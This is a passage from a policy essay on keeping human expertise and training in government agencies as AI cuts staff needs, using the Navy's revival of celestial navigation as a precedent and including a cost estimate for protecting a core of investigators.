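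The Academy's new teaching lasted three hours, which was enough to cover the theory but not to make anyone skilled with a sextant. The Navy's Surface Warfare School offered officers 26 hours, including practice, according to Ocean Navigator. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, shared its materials to help the Navy rebuild the Naval Academy's programme.

Ordering people to practise worked less well. Since 2015, every ship has had to complete a daily celestial navigation exercise. Walter O'Donnell, who teaches ship navigators, asked more than 1,000 students whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said they had (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025, *Ships must practice celestial navigation*). Most admitted that the exercise was the first duty they dropped when administrative work piled up. Prosecutors with a backlog would be tempted to neglect a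 manual-work quota in the same way.

A determined captain can get better results. In February 2022 the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California in five days without electronic navigation on the bridge. The ship was 5 miles off its planned track on the first day and stayed within 2 miles after that. The crew had taken a training series and practised on two earlier ocean crossings. Satellite navigation stayed on in another room, where staff would warn the navigator if the ship strayed more than 10 miles off track. The exercise kept two experts on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and calculations alone took three to four hours.

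By mid-2026 the Navy had lengthened its course for navigators from five weeks to seven and ordered ships to practise on ocean crossings. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* attributes a 17 per cent rise in pass rates among enlisted students to the longer course. The evidence that navigation at sea has improved comes mostly from what crews have told instructors. Fifteen years after it began to bring the training back, the Navy does not seem to have published any fleet-wide test of the skill.

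### Minimum staffing and junior posts

A law could require a minimum number of judges, auditors, inspectors and prosecutors. This would prevent a service from shrinking too far, but it would not give anyone practice. The minimum should count only people who have passed a test without AI, so that trainees don't pad the total as they did at the FAA after the 1981 strike.

Legal minimums can also fail for lack of recruits. In the mid-2010s, American law required the Border Patrol to have at least 21,370 agents, but the agency was more than a thousand short, even though Congress had funded the posts. A government can also protect a group by exempting it from cuts, as the Dutch government did for the police.

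A service cannot maintain a minimum number of experts without juniors to replace those who leave. If six of its 100 investigators leave each year, and 60 per cent of trainees qualify after three years, it needs ten new trainees a year, or 30 in training at any time. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* suggests that governments require employers to disclose AI-linked staff cuts and training spending, and favour suppliers that keep apprenticeships. Disclosure costs little, and apprenticeships at suppliers would maintain some skilled staff outside the state.

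Agencies may hesitate to train people who then leave for banks or law firms. In the model by Singh and colleagues, employers invest less in skills that workers can take elsewhere, unless workers care strongly about what a job teaches them. When workers do care, an employer that cannot raise pay can compete by offering better experience. The model has not been tested on public offices. But most of them have fixed pay scales, so offering real casework might help an audit office recruit.

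### Former officials and written procedures

A reserve of former officials costs little, but it does not last. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation to stay in touch with people who could teach celestial navigation in an emergency. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002 because, as Carraway told Military Times, "the old celestial navigators all passed away". The Navy began to revive the skill nine years later.

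A reserve needs a steady supply of people leaving the service, so it cannot replace junior posts. Its members would need practice, since reinstated American air traffic controllers took four to six months to requalify. Its main political advantage is that a government cannot dismiss people who no longer work for it, though it can stop their pay and deny them access to files.

Written procedures for working without AI preserve institutional memory more than skill. They would set out where the records are, which cases come first and who may decide them. In Park and colleagues' model, recovery from near-total loss is almost three times as fast when people have more to relearn from. Park and colleagues recommend documentation, training programmes and apprenticeships for this reason, but the model cannot show how much a manual alone would help. Procedures are most likely to work if staff rehearse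 them, as the Essex crew did.

### A rough cost for one agency

Suppose an inspection agency employs 500 people, each costing €80,000 a year including overheads, or €40 million in total. AI saves a fifth of everyone's time, the Tony Blair Institute's estimate for the public sector. The agency could then cut 100 posts, save €8 million a year and stop hiring trainees. Suppose it instead exempts a core of 100 investigators from the cut and keeps training their successors.

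| Measure | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core of 100 investigators | 20 more posts than after an equal cut | €1.6 million |
| Junior posts | 30 trainees at €60,000 each | €1.8 million |
| Yearly tests without AI | Three outside assessors for one day per investigator | €0.1 million |
| Test cases and written procedures | Three full-time staff | €0.2 million |
| Reserve | 50 former investigators, ten paid days each | €0.2 million |
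| Total | | €3.9 million |

The 20 extra posts cover both teaching and work done by hand, so the table has no separate line for either. If each trainee takes a third of an expert's time, teaching uses the equivalent of ten posts. If investigators work without AI one day in five and get a fifth less done on those days, making up the lost work uses another four.

The whole package would cost about 10 per cent of the agency's staff budget and almost half of what AI could save. If AI saved half of staff time, the package would cost about €6.3 million of the €20 million saved, or roughly a third. If AI saved only 26 minutes a day, as in the British trial, or about 6 per cent of staff time, the trainees, tests, procedures and reserve alone would use up nearly all the savings, but staff would still be doing most of the work and would need less protection. These figures leave out delays to the public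 and assume the trainees do no useful work, which overstates the cost of the junior posts.

Cutting training can also cost more than it saves. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with software they used aboard their first ship. This saved about $50 million a year, but the Navy had no measure of how the change affected the officers' performance, according to GAO. It returned to classrooms and simulators in late 2010. After the 2017 collisions, it planned to spend more than $467 million by 2025 on better training in ship handling. The Navy's own reviews listed poor training among the contributing factors, but the software course had ended seven years earlier, so it can explain the collisions only in part, if at all.

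### Slower service and sheltered posts

Having officials practise by handling cases without AI may harm the people waiting for their decisions. If AI saves a fifth of the time on each case, an official who works by hand finishes eight cases in the time she could finish ten with AI. Her decisions may also be worse. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues which found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Someone who loses a benefit because a caseworker was practising would be right to be angry.

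Most of this harm is avoidable. Staff can practise on closed cases, or decide a live case before comparing their answer with the AI's, as the Essex kept its satellite navigation running in another room. Both take extra time, but neither gives a citizen a worse decision. An agency can also let staff lose many skills. Registering claims by hand is easy to relearn, so requiring every clerk to complete a quota of them would waste money that the agency could spend on investigators.

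Protected posts can shelter people who do their jobs badly, because managers will be reluctant to dismiss a weak prosecutor if the law sets a minimum number of staff and recruits are scarce. A ruler could also fill the posts with loyalists and claim to have strengthened the service. A well-written rule would protect the number of posts but not the people in them, and would have outsiders run the tests. Even then, a test can show that a prosecutor is able to build a case against a minister, but not that he would be willing to bring it.

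### Rules against a government that wants the capacity gone

A government that is dismantling checks has no reason to pay for investigators who might one day pursue it, and it can withdraw any rules that exist only as a ministerial instruction. Forethought notes that American policy on autonomous weapons has this weakness, because it rests on a defence department directive. Forethought would put rules on government AI into the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It also wants better protection for whistleblowers, and accepts that some safeguards could slow the adoption of AI.

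A law is harder to remove, but a ruler with a parliamentary majority can amend it, and one without a majority can leave posts empty and wait for someone to sue. If he has captured the courts, the lawsuit may achieve nothing. Outside pressure has limits too. The European Union withheld billions of euros from Poland over the independence of its courts, but the PiS government kept most of its changes until it lost power.

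Spreading the capacity across several institutions would probably protect it better than any single rule. Regional audit offices, parliamentary staff, universities and professional bodies could each train some people or hold part of the reserve, ideally with their own budgets. A ruler would then have to attack several institutions to eliminate it. This would cost more than one central programme, and some people would get less practice on large cases.

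The rules could help even if a hostile government abolished them on its first day. Suppose the service still has its 1,000 experts when such a government takes over and hires nobody for eight years. If 6 per cent leave each year, about 610 will remain for the next government. If the service had stopped hiring ten years before the takeover, only about 330 would remain. To get rid of the experts faster, the hostile government would have to dismiss them openly.
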